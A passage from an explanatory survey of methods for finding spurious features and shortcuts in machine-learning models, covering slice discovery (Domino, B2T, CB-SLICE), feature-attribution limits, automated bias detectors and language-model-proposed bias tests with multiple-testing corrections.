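| Subject phrase replaced by a broader one ("a man/a person") | Entailment | 45.7% | 92.5% | 80.3% |

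BERT did worse on exceptions to 17 of the 18 patterns tested in SNLI and QQP, a dataset of question pairs labeled as paraphrases or not. Some of these gaps are very uncertain. The validation set is about a quarter the size of the training set, so it probably contains only about a dozen exceptions to the verb pattern. Exceptions may also be harder for other reasons.

Friedman and colleagues therefore used the grammar to edit examples. In one pair, the first sentence described two black dogs splashing on a beach, and the second described dogs playing with a ball. Making the ball white adds a colour that seems to conflict with "black" but describes a different object, so the correct answer is "neutral". Of the cases like this that BERT got right before the edit, 71.1% had at least one edited version that it labelled "contradiction". For added adjectives, the figure was 45.6%. Counting a case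 as a failure if any version fails raises these percentages, but they are stronger evidence of reliance than the gaps in the table.

To test whether the grammar helped, they compared its patterns with simpler ones that only check which words occur. "Man" in the first sentence and "human" in the second usually means that the subject has become more general, but the same words also occur in "A man is feeding ducks" and "A man is feeding a human", where "human" is the object. The simpler patterns occurred in more examples, but they predicted the label less well and were less strongly related to BERT's errors.

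The method assumes that one tree can describe both sentences in a pair. This is reasonable for SNLI, where workers often wrote the second sentence by adapting the first, but not for pairs with very different structures. Computing time grows with the cube of each sentence's length, so Friedman and colleagues left out the longest pairs, about 20% of SNLI and 30% of QQP. The grammar also tends to split a broad pattern into narrower ones. In QQP, for example, it represented word overlap as many separate matches between particular words.

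### Comparing important words across datasets

None of these scores distinguishes "excellent" from the name of a director whose films get good reviews. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, try to separate such words automatically by assuming that genuine words remain useful in other datasets for the same task. "Good" should matter in both film and restaurant reviews, while "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. Their method has three steps:

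1. Run a trained model on two datasets and score each word's importance in each one. They use the model's attention scores, which indicate how much weight it gives each word, and penalise rare words.
2. Rank the words by the difference between the two scores. Words that are important in only one dataset are candidates.
3. Replace each candidate with near-synonyms and measure the model's accuracy again. If it barely changes, drop the candidate.

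The synonym step is needed for words like "delicious", which is important in restaurant reviews and rare in film reviews but is still a legitimate feature. A model that has learned the meaning of "delicious" should also handle "tasty" correctly.

Wang and colleagues showed crowd workers the top candidate words in example sentences and asked whether each word determined the sentiment. If the workers said no, the word counted as a true shortcut.

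| Share of the top 50 words judged to be shortcuts | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Restaurant reviews | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen product reviews | 78% | 100% | 100% |

Comparing datasets improved results little on film reviews, where the synonym step produced nearly all of the improvement. The workers judged the words themselves, not the model's use of them, so these figures don't measure how strongly the model relied on each word.

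Testing on a dataset with a known bias is more informative. In one such test, a model had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, and the dataset had been altered so that most surgeons were men and most other physicians were women. The method's top 50 included nine of the 12 gendered words that the model should have ignored.

The central assumption can fail, causing the method to miss shortcuts or flag legitimate words. If reviewers on two websites both write "10/10", the rating will look genuine because it is important in both datasets. Similarly, some of the shortcuts in DeGrave and colleagues' X-ray models also worked on the Spanish images. The synonym step may also leave a legitimate word flagged as a shortcut if its replacements are poor. One example in the paper replaces "iPhone" with "ipod" in a review that mentions an app for controlling a television, and the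 model's answer changes from positive to negative.

### Grouping a model's mistakes

Photographs have no obvious equivalent of words to list, and most come without detailed records. Slice discovery instead starts from a model's errors. It looks for slices, which are subsets of the data that share a describable property, on which the model does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that detects collapsed lungs partly by looking for chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The model tends to miss patients who have not yet been treated, but there may be no record of which X-rays show a drain.

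The Domino method has three steps. The first converts each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images get similar lists. The embedding comes from a model such as CLIP, which places images and text in the same space, so a picture of a snowy street lies close to the words "snowy street".

Next, it fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of $k$ groups. Each group has its own typical embeddings, true labels and predictions. For example $i$, let $z_i$ be the embedding, $y_i$ the true label and $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction of the model under test. Domino chooses the groups $S_1, \dots, S_k$ to maximise

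$$\sum_i \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much weight Domino gives to labels and predictions when it groups images. For example, a classifier might often mistake cats outdoors for dogs. If $\gamma$ is zero, Domino groups images only by appearance and may put all the outdoor pictures together, whether the classifier got them right or wrong. If $\gamma$ is very large, Domino groups all the cats mistaken for dogs, wherever they are. A value in between can isolate the outdoor cats that the classifier gets wrong.

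Finally, Domino describes each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, which removes what all cats have in common. It then searches a long list of phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the result. In this case, that phrase might be "lawn".

To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 settings, each with a known slice that the model handled badly. They planted three kinds of slice in photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity: rare subgroups, subgroups that break a correlation, and subgroups with many wrong labels. Some of the models were simulated, with random errors outside the planted slice. A real model may have other weaknesses, so a method that misses the planted slice could still have found a genuine one.

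Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top phrase was the name of the planted slice or a synonym in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of slice.

The results were less favourable for slices that break a correlation, which are the most relevant to spurious features. On photographs with such slices, the mixture model did worse than a simple baseline that groups examples by true label and prediction. This makes sense when the model being tested relies heavily on one cue. Most of the collapsed lungs that the X-ray model misses will be in patients without drains, so collecting the misses nearly isolates the slice, although a person still has to notice that the drains are missing.

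Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give users a false sense of security, and they recommend still running ordinary evaluations on representative, accurately labelled test sets.

### Keywords from captions

Domino can only choose descriptions from a list prepared in advance. B2T (Bias-to-Text), a method from 2024, avoids this by having a captioning model describe each misclassified image and then extracting common keywords from the captions. Kim, Mo and colleagues, in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, score each keyword $a$ by

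$$s(a) = \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{wrong}}) - \text{sim}(a, D_{\text{correct}})$$

where $\text{sim}$ is the average similarity, according to CLIP, between the keyword and a set of images. $D_{\text{wrong}}$ and $D_{\text{correct}}$ are the images of one class that the classifier got wrong and right.

The subtraction matters because a keyword can be common among the errors just because it is common throughout the dataset. For the waterbird class in the Waterbirds dataset, "bamboo" scored 2.85 and "forest" 2.27, while "bird" scored −0.17. All five captioning models produced the keywords "forest" and "bamboo", but only one produced "rainforest".

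Kim and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's performance on images that match the keyword. This is weak evidence for the method, because both quantities compare the same CLIP similarities between images the classifier got right and images it got wrong. Retraining is a better test. They used the keywords to guess each training image's group, then trained a classifier with Sagawa and colleagues' method, which focuses on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.7%, about the same as with the true group labels (89.9%) and far above ordinary training (62.6%).

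B2T also suggested biases that nobody had planted. In ImageNet, it produced the keyword "flower" for ants that CLIP had classified as bees. In Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from countries with different income levels, it produced "cave" for wardrobes and "fire" for stoves that an ImageNet classifier had misclassified. Wardrobes in the poorer countries often stood in dark rooms, and stoves there often had an open flame.

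Some keywords revealed faulty labels rather than biases. For example, "bee" was a keyword for ImageNet pictures that were labelled "fly" but showed bees. In such cases the classifier was right, and retraining it to avoid the supposed bias would have made it worse. Kim and colleagues leave the final judgement to users. They also caution that captioning models trained on web images may describe medical or satellite images poorly.

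### Clustering errors by concept

A caption can describe what the misclassified images have in common without identifying what caused the errors. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) try to identify the cause with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts named concepts, such as "black wing" or "medium size", and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Changing a predicted concept by hand shows how much the predicted label depends on it.

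CB-SLICE first finds the concepts whose predictions most affect the model's answer on misclassified examples. It then clusters those examples with a mixture model similar to Domino's, so that examples in a slice tend to share both their true concepts and their predicted ones. It explains a slice by listing the concepts that would most change an example's membership in it if they were altered.

Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets with known weaknesses. The table shows precision at 10, which is the share of a slice's ten most typical examples that belong to the matching known group.

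| Dataset | Domino, ordinary network | Domino, concept model | CB-SLICE, concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Celebrity photographs | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

CB-SLICE had an important advantage in the comparison because its list of concepts included the attributes that defined the known groups, such as the background in Waterbirds and the red colouring of some digits. The comparison therefore shows that CB-SLICE can pick the right concept from a list that contains it. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that it may do worse when the list is incomplete or contains errors.

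Its explanations can still reveal something new about a well-known dataset. One slice contained landbirds that the model had mistaken for waterbirds, and the main explanation was that the model had wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the birds annotated as medium-sized are waterbirds, so size is a strong cue. The model classified about 80% of landbirds over water correctly, so the background alone could not explain the errors. Whether size is spurious is debatable, since it is a real property of the bird.

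For other slices, the model predicted all the listed concepts correctly but still gave the wrong answer. In the digits dataset, for example, the researchers had coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red, and the model failed on the uncoloured pairs. It recognised each digit but had rarely seen two 1s together without the colour.

The method requires training a concept bottleneck model, so developers who want to audit another kind of model would be studying a substitute for it. The two models may learn the same biases if they are trained on the same data, but developers would need to check this.

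### Whether slices help people

Most evaluations of slice discovery check whether a method recovers a group that researchers already know about. In practice, a person has to look at a slice, decide what its images have in common and act on that conclusion. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people reach correct conclusions this way.

They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Domino and PlaneSpot, a similar method, each produced 20 slices. For comparison, the researchers made another 20 from randomly chosen misclassified images. Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning looked at 12 slices each, without knowing where they came from. For each slice, the students saw up to 20 images with the errors marked, described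 a group on which they thought the model did badly, and selected the images that fitted the description.

This produced 180 hypotheses. To check them, Johnson and colleagues searched for a new sample of images matching each description and measured the model's accuracy on it. A hypothesis counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on these images than on images of the object in general. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the hypotheses.

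| Source of the slice | Correct hypotheses | Average number of images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Both methods produced slices with significantly more fitting images than random errors did, but only Domino led to a significantly higher share of correct hypotheses. The evidence on correctness is weaker than 136 independent observations would be, because each student supplied several hypotheses and each slice received three. Domino still seems to have helped, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses it led to were wrong.

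Hypotheses based on coherent slices were no more likely to be correct than the others. The correlation between the number of images that fitted a description and whether the hypothesis was correct was only 0.06. When at least 15 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices.

A coherent slice can mislead. Suppose a model detects 800 of 1,000 giraffes. Trees are visible in 300 of the photographs, and the model detects 240 of those giraffes, so its accuracy is 80% with or without trees. It still misses 60 giraffes near trees, so a method that groups similar-looking errors could easily produce a slice with 16 of these and four detected giraffes near trees. Someone looking at the slice would see trees in every picture and an accuracy of 20%, and would naturally conclude that trees confuse the model.

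The method caused this mistake by selecting images partly because the model had failed on them, so the error rate in the slice is a poor guide to the error rate on other photographs with trees. A new sample chosen for its trees, without regard to errors, would show the usual 80%. B2T's subtraction partly guards against this mistake. Trees are equally common among the detected and missed giraffes, so "trees" should score close to zero. CB-SLICE clusters only misclassified examples, so its users need to compare them with correctly classified ones themselves.

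A correct hypothesis about where a model fails may still not involve a spurious feature. All three students who saw one slice of broccoli pictures thought the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. If they were right, the model may have learned to expect broccoli beside other vegetables, or the pieces may be small and half covered in cheese. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would have to change the surroundings while keeping the broccoli equally visible.

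The three students who saw the same slice gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and three different descriptions for 30%. Several students asked to see more images than the 20 in the slice, and one wanted to search for other images to test a description before submitting it. Johnson and colleagues suggest adding such a search to the tools and having it look for images that contradict the user's hypothesis.

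## Explanations and internal features as bias detectors

Slice discovery works only if a model makes mistakes, so it misses a spurious feature that gives the right answer on all the available data. An alternative is to study how the model arrives at its answers, right or wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds of explanation that people use for this purpose:

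- Feature attribution gives each part of an input a number for how much it drove the output. For an image, the numbers form a heatmap.
- A concept direction is a direction in a model's internal state that matches a describable property, such as "contains a hospital tag".
- Training point ranking lists the training examples that most affected the model's answer to a given input.

The simplest attribution is the gradient. If $f_k(x)$ is the model's score for class $k$ and $x_i$ is one pixel, the attribution is $|\partial f_k / \partial x_i|$, or how fast the score changes as the pixel changes. SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline, often an all-black image, to the real one. To detect bias with any of these methods, a person looks through heatmaps of the attributions for bright regions that should not affect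 the prediction.

To find a concept direction, a tester collects images with and without a tag, records the activations $h$ in one layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The classifier's weights form a vector $v$ that points towards "tag". The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept is then

$$\nabla_h f_k \cdot v$$

One test checks whether moving a model's internal state towards "tag" raises the class score for most images of the class. Unlike an ordinary probe, it measures whether the score responds to the tag. But the tester has to think of tags before running it.

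### Asking people about a network's own features

Singla and Feizi avoided the need for a list of suspects by letting the network supply the candidates. Their method, which produced the Salient ImageNet dataset, has four steps:

1. Take a network trained to resist small malicious changes to its inputs. Neurons in such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise.
2. For each class, multiply the average activation of each neuron in the second-to-last layer by its weight for that class. Keep the five neurons with the largest products.
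3. Show five workers the images that activate a neuron most, with heatmaps and with altered versions that activate it even more. The workers judge whether the pattern belongs to the main object.
4. Use the neuron's heatmaps to mark the same pattern on 65 images of the class.

The second step doesn't depend on whether the network's answers are right, so the method can find cues that cause no errors in the available data. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious pattern, and for "miniskirt", "seatbelt" and "space bar", all five patterns were spurious. The marking also worked well, since for 152 of the 160 spurious patterns, most workers agreed that the strongest and weakest of the 65 images showed the same thing.

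These judgements concern the robust network, so Singla and Feizi also tested ordinary networks by adding noise to the marked regions. One network classified 95.4% of "drake" images correctly. Noise on any spurious region, such as the water, reduced its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on the core regions, such as the head, reduced it by at most 4.6.

In 34 of the 93 classes, adding noise to some spurious region did at least 20% more damage than adding it to some core region. This criterion is lenient because it allows the most damaging spurious region to be compared with the least damaging core region.

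The search probably also missed spurious patterns further down the ranking, since such patterns were more common among the fourth and fifth neurons than among the first three. Singla and Feizi warn that the method may miss properties with no particular location in the image, such as a person's gender.

### Planted artifacts and users who don't know about them

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations would reveal a spurious feature to someone who did not already suspect it. As the spurious feature, they added a hospital tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. The tasks were judging bone age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds.

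They checked that each model really used its signal. Their spurious score takes images without the signal that the model assigns to some other class, and measures how often adding the signal switches the answer to the planted class $j$:

$$\Pr\big(\text{answer with signal} = j \mid \text{answer without signal} \neq j\big)$$

A model counted as spurious if this was above 0.85, and as clean if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

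They then measured the visual similarity between heatmaps, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows the range of similarity scores for the tag across four attribution methods. The "ideal" heatmap marks only the tag.

| Heatmaps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
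| Clean model on tagged images, and the ideal | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Spurious model and clean model, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The first row shows that heatmaps can confirm a suspicion that a model relies on a visible tag. In the second row, heatmaps gave false alarms by also marking the tag for models that did not use it. For plain gradients on dogs, the clean model's heatmaps were slightly closer to the ideal (0.76) than the spurious model's (0.71).

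The third row represents a user who does not know about the tag and has only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert this user. The numbers are hard to interpret, though. For three of the four methods the similarity is fairly weak, so the heatmaps did differ, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a model is defective, since two clean models might differ just as much.

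Blur was harder to detect. None of the attribution methods reliably indicated it, even for a tester who knew to look for it.

Concept directions detected the tag and the stripes when the tester supplied the right concept, but again missed the blur. They raised no false alarms on clean models. When the tester supplied only six clinical concepts, such as the wrist, the scores of spurious and clean models did not differ significantly. With so few concepts, this is weak evidence of no difference. Training point ranking also worked only if the tester chose a test image that contained the signal.

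The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some received a warning about possible spurious signals. The table shows median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
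|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious model. Without a warning, heatmaps and concept scores lowered the spurious model's median rating from 4 to 3 and left the clean model's at 4. These explanations may therefore have hinted at the problem, but a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from deploying the model.

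### Information that people cannot see

In response, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the human user with a classifier in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. For each of three artifacts (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that used the artifact and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested whether it could tell from a single explanation if one of the remaining 60 models used the artifact. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 50% means it found no useful information in the explanations.

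The hardest case is an image without the artifact, from a class that was never paired with it. The table shows the range of scores in this case on two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes.

| Explanation | dSprites | 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 59%–69% | 98%–100% |
| Influential training examples | 71%–86% | 62%–84% |
| Concepts | 58%–65% | 56%–64% |

According to Cardozo and colleagues, the 3dshapes heatmaps in this case show no obvious problem to a human viewer, yet the classifier was almost always right.

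The two papers disagree about how to measure an explanation's usefulness. In the 3dshapes test where the artifact was a square, heatmaps from the spurious and clean models had a similarity of 0.83 on images without the square. Adebayo and colleagues would call that high and expect the explanation to be useless, but the classifier told the models apart every time. In another test, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the similarity measure for known signals, compared with 1.000 for perfect heatmaps. On Cardozo and colleagues' score, the noise got 51% and the perfect heatmaps got 82%. These results are good evidence that visual similarity is a poor measure of how much an explanation reveals.

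The results are compatible on the main question, however, because Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person could notice an unfamiliar artifact, while Cardozo and colleagues asked whether explanations contain any trace of it. The classifier had also learned from 70 models known to use the artifact in question. An auditor would not have such models, because anyone who could train them would already know what to look for. Training the classifier on squares and stripes and testing it on noise would match the practical problem more closely.

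### What attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular methods can do no better than guessing, even with a feature that the tester has named. Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if the attributions $\phi_j$ of all the features add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline:

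$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(X_{\text{baseline}})\big]$$

An attribution method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features.

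Suppose a watermark's darkness runs from 0 to 1 and contributes separately to the output. It is 0.8 in the image under study and 0 in the baseline.

- In model A, the contribution rises from 0 to 0.6 as darkness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat.
- In model B, the contribution falls from 0.6 to 0.2 as darkness goes from 0 to 0.4, then rises steadily and is back at 0.6 when darkness is 0.8.

The attribution is the contribution at 0.8 minus the contribution at 0, which is 0.6 for model A and 0 for model B. But making this watermark slightly darker or lighter changes model B's output and not model A's. A tester who used these attributions to judge sensitivity to small changes would be wrong about both models.

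The theorem generalises this. Suppose a tester uses only the attribution to decide whether a model responds to changes in a feature within some range. Let sensitivity be the worst-case probability of flagging a model that responds, and specificity the worst-case probability of clearing one that doesn't. Then

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

and a coin toss does equally well. The result has two main assumptions. The baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes, as an all-black image usually does. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line behaviour elsewhere, which neural networks of reasonable size can do.

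This means that an attribution, whether high or zero, does not establish whether a model is sensitive to a spurious feature such as a watermark. But the theorem's first assumption excludes an important case, in which a tester wants to know what happens when the watermark is removed entirely and uses an image without it as the baseline. That baseline falls inside the range, so the theorem does not apply. In the example, removing the watermark lowers model A's output by 0.6, as the attribution indicates.

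The theorem also concerns the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. However, the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, whereas a person looking for a watermark considers many pixels together.

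Their alternative is to change the feature repeatedly and observe the output. Suppose the output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as the feature. With $n$ random changes of up to $\delta$, a tester can detect an effect of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

and no false alarms. If $L$ is 1, $\delta$ is 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, five changes give a 92% chance of detection. For ten pixels that vary together, a similar chance requires roughly 20,000. This is a form of counterfactual editing, so it can test a suspected feature but does not suggest one.

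### Replacing the human inspector

Three methods use a numerical rule to determine what counts as a bias, so nobody has to spot it in a heatmap. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) probes a model with gradients. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) traces connections between concepts inside vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines many existing detectors in a toolkit for medical images.

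| Method | What counts as a detection | Tested on | Planted or natural bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient probes (May) | A concept's bias score exceeds 0.55 | Coloured digits, Waterbirds, celebrity photographs | Planted in the first two; natural but artificially strengthened in the third |
| Concept circuits (September) | A concept strongly influences a class but is rarely active in its images | Two ImageNet classes | Natural |
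| ShortKit-ML (April) | Enough detectors agree | Artificial embeddings, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs | Planted in the first; natural in the others |

#### Gradient probes

Vitry and colleagues first split a model's activations on small image patches into recurring concepts, eight or ten for each class. They do this with non-negative matrix factorisation, which describes each activation as a sum of concept vectors in amounts that cannot be negative. They then take misclassified images from a labelled audit set and move the activations $a$ one step in the direction that reduces the error $\mathcal{L}$:

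$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a \mathcal{L}$$

where $d$ is the size of the step. For the waterbird class, a concept's bias score is the average of two net shares: how often the step switches the concept on for waterbirds that the model missed, and how often it switches the concept off for landbirds that the model called waterbirds.

The reasoning is that a misclassified waterbird still looks like a waterbird, so the correction will mostly add water. But if the bird itself is hard to recognize, for example because reeds hide half of it, the correction might add bird features instead, and the method would flag a core concept as spurious.

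On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts matched the background well. Suppressing them without retraining the model raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. On the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, although the flagged concepts were only weakly related to gender. Many showed hair, lips or eye make-up, which may be partial proxies for gender.

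On the coloured digits, the method raised some false alarms. It flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 of about 80 concepts, depending on the audit set, in models trained without a colour bias. Suppressing these concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% or 75.5%. Vitry and colleagues point out that no concept in these models scored above 0.7, so a higher threshold would have prevented the false alarms, but it would also miss more real biases.

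#### Concept circuits

Chen and colleagues train a transcoder, which imitates part of a network's computation using concepts of which only a few are active at a time. It is related to the sparse autoencoder, a tool that researchers have also applied to AI judges. The transcoder's weights are the same for every image, so the link from concept $s$ to a later concept $t$ can be calculated directly:

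$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

Here $W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l}$ is what concept $s$ adds at layer $l$, and $W_{\text{enc}}^{t}$ is the pattern that activates concept $t$. For each class, they choose the concept that most affects the class score, then look for concepts that are strongly linked to it but rarely active at the same time.

The method identified "graffiti" as a candidate bias for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, both of which an earlier study had also found. The agreement is encouraging, but we can't tell from two examples how many biases the method misses or how many of its candidates are false.

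There are reasons to expect both kinds of error. Chen and colleagues report that unrelated concepts can have large weights between them, especially if they rarely activate together. They correct for this by multiplying each weight by how often the two concepts are active together, but that also lowers the scores of the rare pairs the search is meant to find. The search would also miss a cue that nearly always accompanies the object, because the method classifies concepts with strong links and frequent co-activation as causal. For example, water would probably count as a causal concept for drakes.

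They also used the transcoder to correct a Waterbirds classifier, raising its accuracy on waterbirds over land from 48% to 71%. They did this by comparing images with known backgrounds, so it didn't test whether the method could discover a bias. People still have to look at images to work out what each concept means.

#### ShortKit-ML

ShortKit-ML works on embeddings and, like G-AUDIT, can test only recorded attributes, such as the patient's sex. It looks for information about the attribute beyond what the diagnosis accounts for. Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that finding such information does not show that a model relies on it.

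The first test ran 12 detectors on artificial embeddings in which some of the numbers were shifted for one group. Five detectors flagged a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, and eight flagged shifts of 0.8 or more. Three detectors also flagged every dataset with no shift. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms.

On real images they used 13 detectors. The last column leaves out the three that always raise an alarm.

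| Embeddings and attribute | Detectors that agree, out of 13 | Out of the remaining 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert X-rays, sex | 6–8 | 3–5 |
| CheXpert X-rays, age or race | 6–7 | 3–4 |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays, sex | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| MIMIC-CXR X-rays, age or race | 5 | 2 |
| Celebrity photographs, gender-related labels | 10 | 7 |

In each model, exactly the same detectors flagged age and race, although the two attributes are very different. Cajas and colleagues attribute this to the yes-or-no thresholds, which hide differences in strength.

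Agreement among detectors can also understate what a model encodes. In the full MIMIC-CXR sample, at most six detectors agreed on sex, below the threshold of seven that prevented false alarms on the artificial data. Yet a simple probe recovered sex from the embeddings of one of these models with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.99 out of 1.

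## Language models that propose biases and test them

Many automatic searches need either a record of each attribute or a person to work out what a cluster or heatmap shows. A language model can help with both, because it can read a sample of inputs and describe features that might act as shortcuts. Most methods that use one this way follow some or all of three steps:

1. Propose. The language model lists candidate features, usually after reading some examples.
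2. Filter. Statistical tests discard candidates that don't predict the label, or that may do so only by chance.
3. Test. The researchers edit inputs to add or remove a feature, then measure the average change in the output of the target model, which is the model they want to audit.

Language models can propose biases cheaply. Ravuru and Srivastava, whose UNMASK method uses all three steps, paid about $1.40 for 625 candidates. But the more candidates researchers test, the more will look significant by chance.

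### False alarms among 100 candidates

Suppose a language model proposes 100 features and none is related to the label. If researchers accept every feature with a p-value below 0.05, they should expect five false positives, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction, which Gardner and colleagues applied to single words, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0005 here. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but also rejects many real effects.

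The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last rank $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

It then accepts every candidate up to that rank. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the accepted candidates will be false alarms on average. In this invented example, 11 of the 100 candidates have p-values below 0.05, and the table shows the first six.

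| Rank | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | Accept | Accept |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | Reject | Accept |
| 4 | 0.0023 | 0.0020 | Reject | Accept |
| 5 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | Reject | Accept |
| 6 | 0.0090 | 0.0030 | Reject | Reject |

The fourth candidate misses its limit, but the researchers still accept it because the fifth meets its limit. Without a correction, they would accept all 11 candidates, and nearly half would probably be false alarms.

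Both corrections protect only against chance. The word "excellent" really does predict favourable reviews, so it would pass either one.

### Candidates written as code

UNMASK's main idea is to write each candidate as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. The same rule can then count examples, confirm that an edit has removed a feature, and divide the data into groups. For MNLI, the search had five stages:

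1. GPT-4o read 5,000 examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed 625 rules.
2. Removing duplicates and faulty code left 172 rules. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked whether each rule did what its description promised.
3. The researchers tested every rule against every label on 70% of the examples, with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, and retested the survivors on the other 30%. They kept the ten highest-scoring rules that did not largely duplicate one another.
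4. They checked whether the target models, BERT and RoBERTa, gave a rule's usual label too often on examples where the rule was true but the label was wrong. All ten rules passed.
5. GPT-4o rewrote examples to make a rule false while keeping the correct label. Code confirmed the first condition, and Qwen3-32B judged the second. A model counted as relying on the feature if its probability for the usual label fell by at least 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

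The retest in the third stage matters because the first round tends to select rules whose correlations happen to be unusually strong in that part of the data. That round ran 516 tests, so a Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value of about 0.0001 or lower, while the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepted values up to 0.004.

BERT relied on nine of the ten features and RoBERTa on six. The table shows five of them.

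| Feature in MNLI | Usual label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Change in BERT's probability (points) | Relied on by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | Both |
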